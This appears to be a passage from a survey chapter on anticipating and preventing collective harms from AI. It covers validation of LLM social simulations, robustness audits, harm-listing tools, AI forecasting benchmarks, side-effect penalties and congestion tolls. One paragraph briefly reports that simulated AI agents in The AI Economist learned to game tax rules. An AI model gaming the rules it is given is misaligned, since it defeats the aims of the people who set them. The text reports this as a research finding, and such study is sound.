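The Stanford agents answered questions separately, so their accuracy doesn't directly measure how a group of them would behave. A tiny error about individuals can change the result for the whole group. In the Schelling example, suppose the modeller assumes that people are content if exactly a third of their neighbours are like them, but they actually want more than a third. The model correctly predicts whether eight of the ten people on the starting board are content. But it also predicts that nobody moves and the board stays mixed, whereas the real people would segregate completely.

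Errors shared by all agents are especially harmful because they don't average out. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) cites several studies in which the models' answers varied much less than people's. In the earlier example of drivers choosing between two roads, traffic became chaotic because everyone reacted the same way on the same day. A simulation whose agents are too similar could predict such chaos for a city where it would never happen.

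Matching the real world's overall patterns is not enough either, because different rules can produce the same pattern. Landlords who refused tenants of one kind, or higher rents on one side, could also have produced the segregated board, and these causes call for different remedies. Likewise, many mechanisms can concentrate followers on a few users, so seeing this on Larooij and Törnberg's platform is only weak evidence that it works like a real one.

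A language model may also reproduce a known result because descriptions of it appeared in its training data. Agents asked to act like partisan social media users, for example, may reproduce what the extensive research on echo chambers describes. Madden argues that language models match patterns from their training data, which can work well in familiar situations but fail in new ones. Memorization can't explain every success, because in one study she cites, GPT-4 predicted the results of unpublished experiments. But the training data may contain no close precedent for a new AI system.

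Many simulations have not been compared with real data, even in a basic way. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review by Larooij and Törnberg, found that many studies relied solely on subjective judgements of whether the agents seemed believable. The review was published as *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports that the field has no agreed way to validate its models, and warns against using untested simulators for high-stakes decisions.

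### Robustness audits

A robustness audit checks whether a result survives reasonable changes to the simulation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows why such audits matter using the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none.

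Two agents played this game for ten rounds. Both had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise points, and the researchers varied only the layout of its description. With GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower when the description was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph with the same meaning. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have concluded that layout doesn't matter.

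The second case study was a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. When like-minded agents were slightly more likely to be connected at the start, the share of interactions between them rose from 46% to 54%. Showing each agent ten posts instead of five also strengthened the separation, but changing how much the agents remembered had no significant effect.

Ye and colleagues interpret these two kinds of sensitivity differently. A result that depends on the connections between agents may be sound but apply only to certain networks, because connections between people matter in real life. They treat a result that depends on bullet points as an artefact, since bullet points have no real-life counterpart. They suspect that such small changes grow as they spread through a large society, but the audit doesn't show this directly because it tested layout only on pairs of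 agents.

Full audits require a lot of computation. Testing every combination of five design choices with three options each, on four models with 30 runs per combination, would take 29,160 runs. Changing one choice at a time would take 1,320, but even that could be slow, since each of Larooij and Törnberg's runs took several hours. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the choices most likely to affect the claim in question, and requiring more evidence for policy advice than for exploration. Wu and Xiao's method of predicting effects across population sizes can also narrow down which sizes to simulate.

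### What a simulation can establish

The most modest claim a simulation can support is that an outcome is possible. One run can establish this for the model, as Schelling's board does for segregation without strong prejudice, but it does not show that mild preferences caused the segregation of any actual city. Such a result can still help people prevent harm because it suggests what to measure after a release. A simulation in which no harm appears does not show that harm is impossible, because the agents may have had no way to cause it. Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users, for instance, could not leave the platform or send private messages.

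A stronger claim is that one remedy works better than another within the simulation. Larooij and Törnberg's results support this claim for inequality of attention, which fell far more when the newest posts were shown first than under any other reform. But they report repeating only the unreformed simulation with other language models, so the reforms might rank differently with a different model.

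Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, show how such a ranking can mislead. They tested ways to interest people in reliable news on 13,835 simulated users, each of whom saw 40 posts at a time. Without changes, users engaged with news 0.03 times per feed on average. Adding two news posts raised this to 0.23, and adding four raised it to 0.36. Adding two and attributing them to celebrities raised it to 0.35, and placing two at or near the top of the feed raised it to 1.62.

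The study compared the simulated effect of adding posts with the results of an experiment on real YouTube users. For each percentage point of additional news in the YouTube feed, the news share of what people watched rose by 1.36 points. In the simulation, the news share of users' likes, comments and other reactions rose by 1.33 points with two added posts and 1.11 with four. The similarity is encouraging, although the two studies measured different behaviour on different platforms.

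However, the comparison doesn't cover the winning method. Without any intervention, 70% of the simulated users' reactions went to the first three of the 40 posts. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll through it. The language model instead receives the whole feed as one long text and may give too much weight to the beginning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the benefit of placing news at the top.

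The strongest claim is that an outcome will occur, and the evidence that simulations can support it is thin. *OASIS* (2024), the simulator that Li and colleagues built on, reproduced the spread of 198 real posts with an error of about 30%, and its chains of reposts were shorter than the real ones. The hurricane simulation roughly matched real events, but only for one storm. Both reconstructed the past, where researchers can adjust a model until it fits. In a convincing test, researchers would publish a simulation's prediction before running the experiment on people, as Li and colleagues propose. Until simulations pass such tests regularly, they can help researchers decide which reforms to try on people and which harms to watch for, but they cannot show that a system is safe to release.

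## Forecasting by the judgement of language models

Running a simulated society can take hours of computation, and the result depends on many design choices. A quicker way to anticipate the harms of a planned AI system is to ask a language model directly. It can list harms that might occur, give the probability of a particular event, or predict how much an action will change something. Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at the others. Language models easily produce plausible lists, and the best forecasting systems built on them now predict many short-term events about as well as expert human forecasters. Language models also predict the results of economic trials fairly well, but have done much worse at predicting what happens among competing agents.

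### Lists of possible harms

Many harms of new technologies resemble harms that older ones have already caused. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) presents a searchable catalogue of such cases. The researchers' software collected 42,405 articles about social media, voice assistants and virtual reality from four technology magazines, and kept the 2,616 that described harm to society. GPT-3.5 summarised the harm in each article and assigned it to one of ten areas of life, such as health or politics. The researchers checked 50 of the summaries and found that 42 were accurate.

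To test the catalogue, the researchers asked nine computer scientists to list harms in their own field. On average, the participants listed 6.1 harms from memory, then added 3.9 with a web search and another 7.0 with BLIP. The gain from BLIP is impressive because they had already listed the obvious harms, though it is not surprising that they found more by reading a catalogue of published harms. The researchers counted any harm that already existed or seemed realistic, whether or not it was likely.

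Language models can also write new examples of harm. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) describes AHA!, an early tool for this. Users describe an AI system and some ways it might misbehave, and GPT-3 writes short stories about the people this could hurt. For their own study, Allaham and Diakopoulos extracted 37,689 pairs from news articles, each with a neutral description of a technology and one harm. The pairs came from 17,590 articles that mentioned harms of AI. They used most of these pairs to train GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, a small open model, to produce a harm when given a description. They compared the results with those of GPT-4 and a standard version of Mistral-7B, neither of which had this training.

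The researchers judged whether each harm was clear, detailed, relevant and plausible. They counted a harm as "plausible" if one could reasonably conclude that it might happen. They rated none of the 1,934 harms that the four models produced as implausible, so the plausibility rating cannot separate likely harms from remote ones. They rated even the misuse of brain implants for mind control "somewhat plausible".

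The models trained on news covered some subjects that GPT-4 neglected. About 7% of the harms in the news sample concerned the governance of AI, compared with less than 1% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 also never mentioned the safety of autonomous vehicles and drones. However, each model named only one harm per technology, so the gaps show what GPT-4 tends to mention first, not what it would omit from a long list. Using news as the standard also favours the models trained on it. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) later pointed out in *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* that their news sample lacked harms such as alienation and loss of agency, so the trained models missed them too. They warn against treating the output as complete.

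*Farsight* (2024), a tool that shows developers possible harms while they design an AI application, came a little closer to forecasting. In its evaluation, 42 participants produced 895 different harms, and three people rated the likelihood and severity of each one. Their ratings could differ widely. For example, they rated the likelihood that an email summariser would leak data from other users' messages as 3, 1 and 2 on a four-point scale.

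Newer tools have made the lists more specific. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) prompts GPT-4.1 for one risk at a time, in fewer than ten words and with concrete details of how it arises. *RiskLens* (2026) credits earlier tools with making possible consequences concrete enough for designers to examine. This helps designers' thinking, but no published study appears to have followed AI systems after release to count how many of the listed harms occurred.

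These tools also start from one AI system and the people it affects, which works better for finding faults in a system than for finding collective harms. The brainstorming tool's example of a good entry is a program that underrates résumés with non-English names. An assistant that improves everyone's résumé without adding jobs has no such fault, and its problem is visible only when one considers the other applicants.

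### A scenario of unplanned social scoring

Experts can describe interactions between systems by writing a scenario, a story about how one event might lead to another. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, imagine a welfare state in which AI agents act for both citizens and public authorities. In their scenario, nobody plans a system of social scoring, but one develops in five steps:

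1. An authority's agent estimates the risk that an applicant is committing fraud. It may not use ethnicity, but it uses postcodes and other data that are correlated with ethnicity.
2. Other authorities receive the label "high risk" without the data or reasoning behind it, and their agents treat it as a fact about the person.
3. Agents trained on similar data reach the same judgement. Each takes the others' agreement as confirmation, although they all share the same error.
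4. The authorities investigate people with the label more often and so find more violations among them, which seems to justify the label.
5. People who cannot find out where the label came from, or challenge it, lose trust in public institutions.

Parts of this scenario have already happened. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, combined data from several authorities and did not tell people that it had labelled them as risks. The government used it only in poor neighbourhoods. But Darius and colleagues know of no welfare system that uses interacting agents of the kind they describe, and they do not claim that the scenario will come true.

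A scenario like this is more useful than a list entry such as "discrimination" because it shows what to watch. For example, an auditor could check whether one authority's risk label changes another's decisions. But detail also makes a story seem more likely than it is. Each added step makes the story more vivid but lowers the chance that all of it will happen. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance, given the steps before it, the whole chain would have a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

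### Why a long list is not a forecast

Suppose one team lists 10 possible harms of a navigation app and 2 of them occur, while another lists 100 and 4 occur. The longer list includes more of the harms that occurred, but the company can't tell from it which 4 to prepare for. Adding entries can only improve a list's chance of including the harms that occur, so the team writing it has no reason to leave anything out.

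A forecast gives a probability to an event defined precisely enough for people to agree later whether it happened. An example is a 30% chance that the average commute in a certain city will be at least five minutes longer a year after the app's release. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The 30% forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if commutes get that much longer and 0.3² = 0.09 if they don't. Lower scores are better, and over many questions, forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they believe.

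### Parity with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares the accuracy of AI systems' forecasts of real events with that of superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

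Half of the evidence comes from questions about data series, such as share prices. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on these in May. The other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute considers them a better test of judgement because they often concern new, one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions.

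The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions, and this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It also warns that failing to find a significant difference does not prove that two groups are equally good.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. It also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, because forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but its objections are reasonable. An analysis from August 2026, *The copier line*, tested 527 entries on the market questions and found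 none that clearly beat the price it had been given. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, so the human forecasters did not clearly improve on the market price either.

Tournaments run by the forecasting website Metaculus avoid relying on an old human baseline, because professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems at about the same time. The AI systems cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best AI systems, on a scale where 0 means equal accuracy and negative scores favour the professionals. The combined AI forecasts scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for summer 2026, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals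 still beat every individual AI system.

The Metaculus results make the claim of near-parity much more credible, at least for events decided within months. They are less informative about the harms of a new AI system, which may take years to appear and usually have no market price or past record for a forecast to start from. Some collective outcomes, such as unemployment, do have long data series, but a correct forecast of a rise in unemployment does not show how much of the rise an AI system will cause.

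### Predicting the results of trials

People deciding whether to release or restrict a system need to know what difference the decision will make. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested whether language models can predict such differences. She gave them the plans that economists had registered before carrying out their studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials. The models had no web access, and their training data ended before the results became public. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

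Vivalt expressed errors in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome varies between people. If monthly incomes have a standard deviation of $1,000, for example, an error of 0.05 standard deviations is $50. Vivalt could fairly test the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, only on the 862 questions from the 21 most recent papers. A simple benchmark predicted that each effect would equal the average effect in the other papers.

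| Forecast | Median error | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| No effect | – | – | 0.040 |

The model's median error was about a third smaller than the benchmark's. Its average error was nearly twice its median error because a few forecasts were far off, and in practice such misses could matter most. The models also gave a range for each effect that was meant to contain the actual effect 80% of the time. The ranges did so about as often as intended, and they were wider for effects that proved harder to predict. Their width could therefore give a decision-maker some idea of when to distrust a forecast.

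Some of the remaining error comes from the trials themselves, since a trial with a limited number of participants measures the true effect imprecisely. However, the questions are a selected group, because most of the 14,103 that Vivalt began with did not correspond to a single number in the published paper. The study also has no human forecasters for comparison.

Even a perfect prediction of a trial's result can mislead when participants affect one another. In the French job-search trial, a model that correctly predicted the difference in outcomes between people who were offered help and people who were not would probably have overstated the programme's net benefit. Forecasting the collective outcome would require asking the model about whole job markets.

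### Forecasting worlds that can be replayed

Real events happen only once, so a single outcome is little evidence of whether a forecast of 30% was right. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by asking 24 language models about simulated worlds. They ran each world up to a certain moment, the snapshot, and gave the models a written report of its state and history. They then continued each world from its snapshot 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city burned in 300 of these replays, the true probability of a fire was 30%, and a forecast of 50% had a squared error of (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04.

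The researchers compared the models with simple forecasts. For events, they used a base rate, the average probability of the same kind of event in the other simulated worlds. For quantities such as population, they added the average change in the other worlds to the current value. For epidemics, they also used a textbook equation.

| Simulated world | What the models forecast | Models that beat the simple forecast |
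|---|---|---|
| City without a mayor | Events with a probability of 5–95% | 17 of 24 |
| City without a mayor | Events with a probability of at most 5% | 16 of 24 |
| City without a mayor | Quantities | 11 of 24 |
| Five rival civilisations | Events with a probability of 5–95% | 0 of 24 |
| Five rival civilisations | Events with a probability of at most 5% | 9 of 24 |
| Five rival civilisations | Quantities | 0 of 24 |
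| Epidemic without vaccination | New infections (compared with the equation) | 7 of 24 |

The computer controlled all five civilisations, which come from the strategy game FreeCiv. On events with a probability between 5% and 95%, the best model had an average squared error of 0.103, compared with 0.074 for the base rate. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 32 percentage points for the model and 27 for the base rate. The models' forecasts correlated only weakly with the true probabilities, at 0.27 or less, compared with 0.47 for the base rate.

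The models also overestimated the probability of rare events. In the city, such events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, with more capable models overestimating less. In the game, the average probability was 2% and the forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. A company that relied on such forecasts would spend much of its effort preparing for harms that almost never occur.

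When the models forecast quantities, however, they tended to underestimate them. They gave a level that the outcome should exceed only 25% of the time. In the game, the outcome exceeded that level 56% of the time at 150 turns into the future. In forecasts of historical measles outbreaks in the United States, the number of cases exceeded it 82% of the time after 20 weeks. A model can overestimate the chance that something will go wrong and still underestimate how far it will spread.

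The textbook equation for epidemics, called the SIR model, divides people into susceptible, infectious and recovered. Its central part is

new infections per day = β · S · I / N,

where S is the number of susceptible people, I the number of infectious people and N the whole population. β is the number of people whom one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. With 4,000 susceptible and 200 infectious people in a population of 5,000, and β = 0.3, there are 48 new infections a day. The new cases raise I and lower S, and the calculation starts again for the next day. This forecast used only information from the report that the models had also received, so the 17 models that did worse could have done better with what they knew.

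### Why the two results differ

Vivalt and Lee and colleagues tested models under very different conditions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Vivalt ran the newest models at very high reasoning settings, which let them reason at length before answering. Lee and colleagues requested the lowest setting wherever they could choose one. Their base rates also had an advantage over the models, because they came from seven similar game worlds that the models had not seen, while the models had only one report. The game may therefore be better evidence about hurried forecasts with little information than about what language models can do.

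These differences probably don't explain everything. Vivalt's benchmark also used the effects in the other papers, which the model had not seen, and GPT-6 Astra still beat it. In ForecastBench-Sim, the same models at the same low settings mostly beat the base rate in the city, but none did so for events of middling probability among the civilisations.

The most likely further reason is that effects in a bounded trial are easier to predict than events driven by many interacting agents. A trial compares two groups over the same period, so anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. Most effects are also fairly small, and thousands of earlier studies suggest what to expect. In the game, one civilisation's attack changes what the other four do next, and the consequences accumulate for up to 150 turns. The models had particular trouble predicting the size of such consequences. When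 the researchers revealed a later event that substantially changed the probability of another, the models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount.

This explanation is a conjecture, because the city and the game differ in other ways. A direct test would give the same models high reasoning settings and reports from the other worlds, and vary only the number of rivals. If the explanation is right, good results on trials are weak evidence that a model can foresee collective harm. Real companies and AI agents may be even harder to forecast than the civilisations, since they can learn new strategies during the forecast period.

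### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A warning that helps to prevent a harm can score badly as a forecast. Suppose a forecaster tells a regulator that trading agents have an 80% chance of causing a market crash this year. The regulator limits the agents' trading, and no crash occurs. The warning gets a Brier score of 0.64, while a forecast of 10% would get 0.01, and lower scores are better. Scoring forecasts this way rewards people for missing dangers that others prevent. The bank's forecasts of default had the opposite effect, since they helped to cause the defaults they predicted.

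The remedy is to ask for two probabilities, one if the regulator acts and one if it doesn't. In the real world, only one of them can be checked. In a simulated world, researchers can replay the same snapshot both ways. In this invented example, they do so 1,000 times each:

| | Forecaster who warned | Complacent forecaster | Replays with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without limits on trading | 80% | 10% | 70% |
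| With limits on trading | 15% | 10% | 10% |

Without limits, the warning has a squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.36 for the complacent forecast. With limits, the complacent forecast does slightly better (0 against 0.0025). Only the replays without limits show which forecaster understood the danger, and the regulator prevented those events.

Lee and colleagues used this method for epidemics. They told the models that a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21, and asked how many people would become infected afterwards. All 23 models that answered every question were more accurate than a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine. Their errors were largest when only a quarter were vaccinated, perhaps because enough people remained susceptible for the epidemic to continue.

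The idea predates these models. In 2017, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, proposed scoring human forecasters on replayed games of Civilization. However, the replays are only as realistic as the simulation, and Lee and colleagues have not tested whether practice on simulated worlds improves forecasts about the real one. They also decided on the vaccinations themselves, regardless of the models' predictions. Whether anyone acts on a real warning depends partly on how alarming the forecast is, and testing that would require simulated officials who read the forecast before deciding.

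## Ways of preventing collective harm

A forecast or an alarm helps only if somebody can act on it. There are four main ways to prevent collective harm, and they differ in how much somebody has to know. Developers can penalise an AI system for its side effects, and authorities can charge agents for the harm they do to others. Designers can loosen the coupling between agents, meaning how strongly one agent's behaviour affects the rest. Companies can also release new systems in stages. In the Braess network, a new link lengthens every trip from 65 minutes to 80 because no driver counts the delay to others. The four remedies would look like this there:

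| Remedy | Use in the Braess network | What somebody must know |
|---|---|---|
| Side-effect penalty | Each navigation app counts the delay that its own advice causes | How one car affects every other driver |
| Charge | Drivers pay a toll on each narrow road | How fast delays grow with traffic, and what a minute is worth to drivers |
| Looser coupling | Apps send different drivers different ways | Which drivers receive the same advice |
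| Staged release | The city first opens the link to a few drivers | What to measure and how to undo the change |

### Penalising side effects

A robot that carries a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, but its designers cannot list everything it should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a general penalty from the robot's reward:

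total reward = task reward − β · d(s, s′).

Here s is the state of the world after an action, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A large task reward can still outweigh the penalty, so a robot that has to make an omelette may break eggs.

The robot's behavior depends heavily on the baseline used to measure its side effects. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one test, this led it to take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt may then put it back, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by asking what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its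 latest action. They then measure how much harder it has become, on average, to reach other states of the world, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized more than breaking one.

None of these methods was designed for harm spread over thousands of people. When the link in the Braess network is full, one more car on a narrow road delays every other driver there by 0.01 minutes (0.6 seconds). A penalty that ignores changes too small to notice would be zero, although the delays add up to about 40 driver-minutes on a road used by 4,000 drivers. A penalty on the average delay would be 0.01β, so β would have to exceed 500 to outweigh the five minutes that the link saves its user. A designer who had tested the app on quiet roads would have no reason to choose such a large value. The baseline also fails because it takes the other drivers' choices as given, so an 80-minute trip counts as normal once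 everyone uses the link.

*Be Considerate* (2021) treats side effects as a proxy for externalities and makes the agent weigh the future welfare of others directly. This is closer to what the Braess network example requires, but the agent then has to know what the others want. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by measuring how much a bystander's actions influence what happens next. In its simulations, an assistant moves boxes in a small grid to help one user while a bystander pursues other goals. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27–96% of the grids. These percentages count any loss, however small, relative to a reference assistant such as one that acts at random, so they don't show how serious the losses were. A measure of which states are still reachable can miss such losses, because a place may remain reachable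 only when someone else clears the way.

A survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, listed side effects of several agents as an open problem. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, later tackled cases where each robot is harmless alone but several together do harm, as when warehouse robots with large shelves block a corridor that people need. Their method has four steps:

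1. Each robot plans the best way to do its own task.
2. A central monitor calculates a joint penalty R for the harm that the combined plans would cause.
3. The monitor divides this penalty between the robots. Robot i gets a share proportional to bᵢ = ½(R\* + R − Rᵢ), where R\* is the largest possible penalty and Rᵢ is the lowest penalty that robot i could have achieved by changing only what it controls. (A tiny constant that prevents division by zero is left out here.)
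4. Each robot plans again, still putting its task first but now avoiding its share of the penalty where it can.

Suppose that R and R\* are both 10, and that one robot could have cut the penalty to 4 by carrying a smaller shelf, while the other could not have reduced it. Their values of b are 8 and 5, so they receive penalties of 6.2 and 3.8. The formula assigns the second robot a smaller share, but still more than a third of the penalty, even though that robot had no way to help.

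In a test with two real robots, the share of harmful states they encountered fell from about 40% with no remedy to 10%. A modified version of an earlier "considerate" method did worse than no remedy, at 47%. Rustagi and Saisubramanian explain that each robot became less careful because it received less of the joint penalty. The fall to 10% is clear, but the ranges around the two higher figures overlap, so the increase to 47% may be due to chance.

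The hardest part is determining which combinations of actions do harm and how much, and the method assumes the monitor can already do this. It also prioritizes each robot's task over avoiding collective harm. In the Braess network, drivers who insist on the fastest route would keep using the link. Traffic would divide in the best way only if they were willing to accept a trip up to 22.5 minutes longer than the fastest one. A toll can impose an equivalent sacrifice in money.

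### Charging for harm to others

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a charge equal to the cost that one more unit of an activity imposes on others. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates it with two roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes a fraction of an hour equal to the share of drivers on it. Selfish drivers all choose the second road because it is never slower, so every trip takes an hour. If they split evenly, the average trip would take 45 minutes. A toll on the second road equal to the delay each driver causes others doubles the road's perceived cost, and drivers then split evenly. Without the toll, a better learning algorithm would not close the 15-minute gap, because selfish drivers are already minimizing their own travel time.

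The same reasoning gives the toll for the Braess network. If x of the 4,000 drivers use the link, the total travel time in minutes is

x · (40 + x/100) + (4,000 − x) · (65 + x/200) = 260,000 − 5x + x²/200.

The average travel time is smallest, at 64.7 minutes, when x = 500 drivers take the link. Each narrow road then carries 2,250 cars, and one more car delays each of them by a hundredth of a minute, or 22.5 minutes in all. The right toll for each narrow road is therefore the value of 22.5 minutes. Drivers on the link need 45 minutes and pay two tolls, while drivers on an old route need 67.5 minutes and pay one. Time and tolls together are worth 90 minutes on either route, so nobody gains by switching.

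| Toll on each narrow road, in minutes' worth of money | Drivers on the link | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4,000 | 80 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 72.5 |
| 15 | 2,000 | 67.5 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 65 |
| 22.5 | 500 | 64.7 |
| 25 or more | 0 | 65 |

To set this toll, the planner must know how fast delays grow with traffic, how long the wide roads take and how much drivers would pay to save a minute. If drivers value an hour at $20, the toll should be $7.50, which is worth 22.5 minutes to them. If they value it at $30, the same toll is worth only 15 minutes and the average trip takes 67.5 minutes. The planner does not need to know how many drivers there are. Using the link reduces total travel time only while each narrow road carries fewer than 2,250 cars, and a toll worth 22.5 minutes keeps more drivers from using it beyond that point. The same toll therefore divides traffic in the best way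 at any level of demand. Closing the link works almost as well with 4,000 drivers, but with 2,000 it would make every trip 15 minutes longer.

It is less clear how precise a tax or toll must be. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a tax set too low leaves part of the externality unpriced. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which proposes a tax on each task that companies automate, argues that even an imprecise tax brings a substantial gain, because the loss grows with the square of the remaining distortion. Both points hold in the Braess network, where a toll of 15 recovers most of the possible gain but a toll of 5 achieves nothing, because every driver still takes the link. The argument for imprecise taxes assumes that agents are already divided between their options, but without a toll, all the drivers in this network take the link. Setting the toll too high is therefore much safer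 here than setting it too low.

Drivers may still dislike a perfect toll because, with the payment counted in minutes, each loses a total of 90 minutes, compared with 80 without tolls. They are better off only if they get the revenue back, which is worth an average of 25.3 minutes per driver and reduces the total to 64.7. *The AI Layoff Trap* finds the same for companies, which reach the profits of full cooperation only if the government returns the tax to them.

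In New York, most drivers have paid $9 since January 2025 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan at peak times. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data to compare the city's traffic with that of other large American cities. Speeds in the toll zone rose by 11%. They also rose outside it, especially on roads that drivers use to get to the zone. This is the Braess externality in reverse. The gains outside the zone were often less than 1%, too small for any single driver to notice, but so many trips stay outside the zone that together these gains make up most of the benefit to drivers.

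Opponents of New York's congestion toll, and environmental assessments made before it began, predicted that trucks would avoid Manhattan and pollute neighbourhoods such as those along the Cross Bronx Expressway. *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* (Warren, 2026) reports that the city's health department found no such increase in pollution in the first year, but also little improvement in air quality.

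### Learning the right charge

Planners often don't know how much agents value different choices. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a planner that learns this by alternating between test charges, which reveal how agents react, and the charges that look best so far. Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the error in its estimates, and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

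A planner with 100 agents has to estimate 5,151 numbers per agent if each agent's marginal cost may depend on everyone's actions, including their squares and products. Knowing the structure of the problem can reduce that number. For example, a driver's delay depends on how many cars are on a road, regardless of who is in them. The method also assumes that agents' preferences stay the same and that agents respond only to the current charge. Companies that realised their responses would determine future charges would have a reason to disguise their costs.

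Even a planner with perfect knowledge can pursue the wrong objective. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) analyses institutions that reward cooperation or punish failure to cooperate. The incentives that produce cooperation at the lowest cost can differ from those that leave the population best off after paying for the institution. Welfare can also have several peaks as the incentive grows, so a planner that raises the incentive in small steps may stop at a low peak.

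AI researchers have tried training a planner to find such policies. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained one to set income taxes in a simulated economy where AI agents gathered materials, traded and built houses. Training the planner and agents together is unstable because each new tax changes what the agents should do, so the agents practised under random taxes before the planner began to optimise. With four agents, the planner's taxes scored 8% higher on a measure of overall welfare and 12% higher on the balance of equality and productivity than taxes set by the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula. The gains persisted even though the agents learned to game the tax rules. Zheng and colleagues warned against applying the results to any real economy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of the tax policies depends on the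 chosen measure of welfare and on agents having no way to respond outside the simulation's rules.

A successor, *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), measures success in the same economy as equality multiplied by productivity. One competing method increased equality but reduced productivity so much that its score was lower. Using this measure involves a political judgement that doubling equality makes up for halving productivity.

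In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models for both the planner and 100 workers, whose incomes and backgrounds resembled those in US census data. The workers chose how many hours to work, and everyone received an equal share of the tax revenue. The planner's taxes raised measured welfare by 93% compared with actual US federal rates, while a systematic search found taxes that raised it by 114%. These gains seem too large to be a reliable guide to policy, probably in part because of how welfare was measured. Workers whose persona disliked the tax schedule could lose about half their utility, so satisfying them could nearly double it.

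The more useful finding is that welfare was higher when the planner gave workers time to adapt to tax changes. It reached 90% of the best attainable level when the planner waited 128 steps between changes, but only 62% when it waited 8. An AI system that adjusts a toll or tax faster than people can respond would learn from misleading data.

Incentives can also steer AI agents. In a small simulation in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), a subsidy led a learning agent to take a cleaner detour, even though its own objective was only to reach its goal quickly. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested five remedies on six language models across 1,535 games. Without any remedy, the models made the best choice for the group 62% of the time. Contracts raised this by only 3 percentage points, while a mediator raised it by 31. The payoffs in formal games are known in advance, but in a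 market of AI agents from many companies, most of the effort would go into working out who harms whom.

### Loosening the coupling

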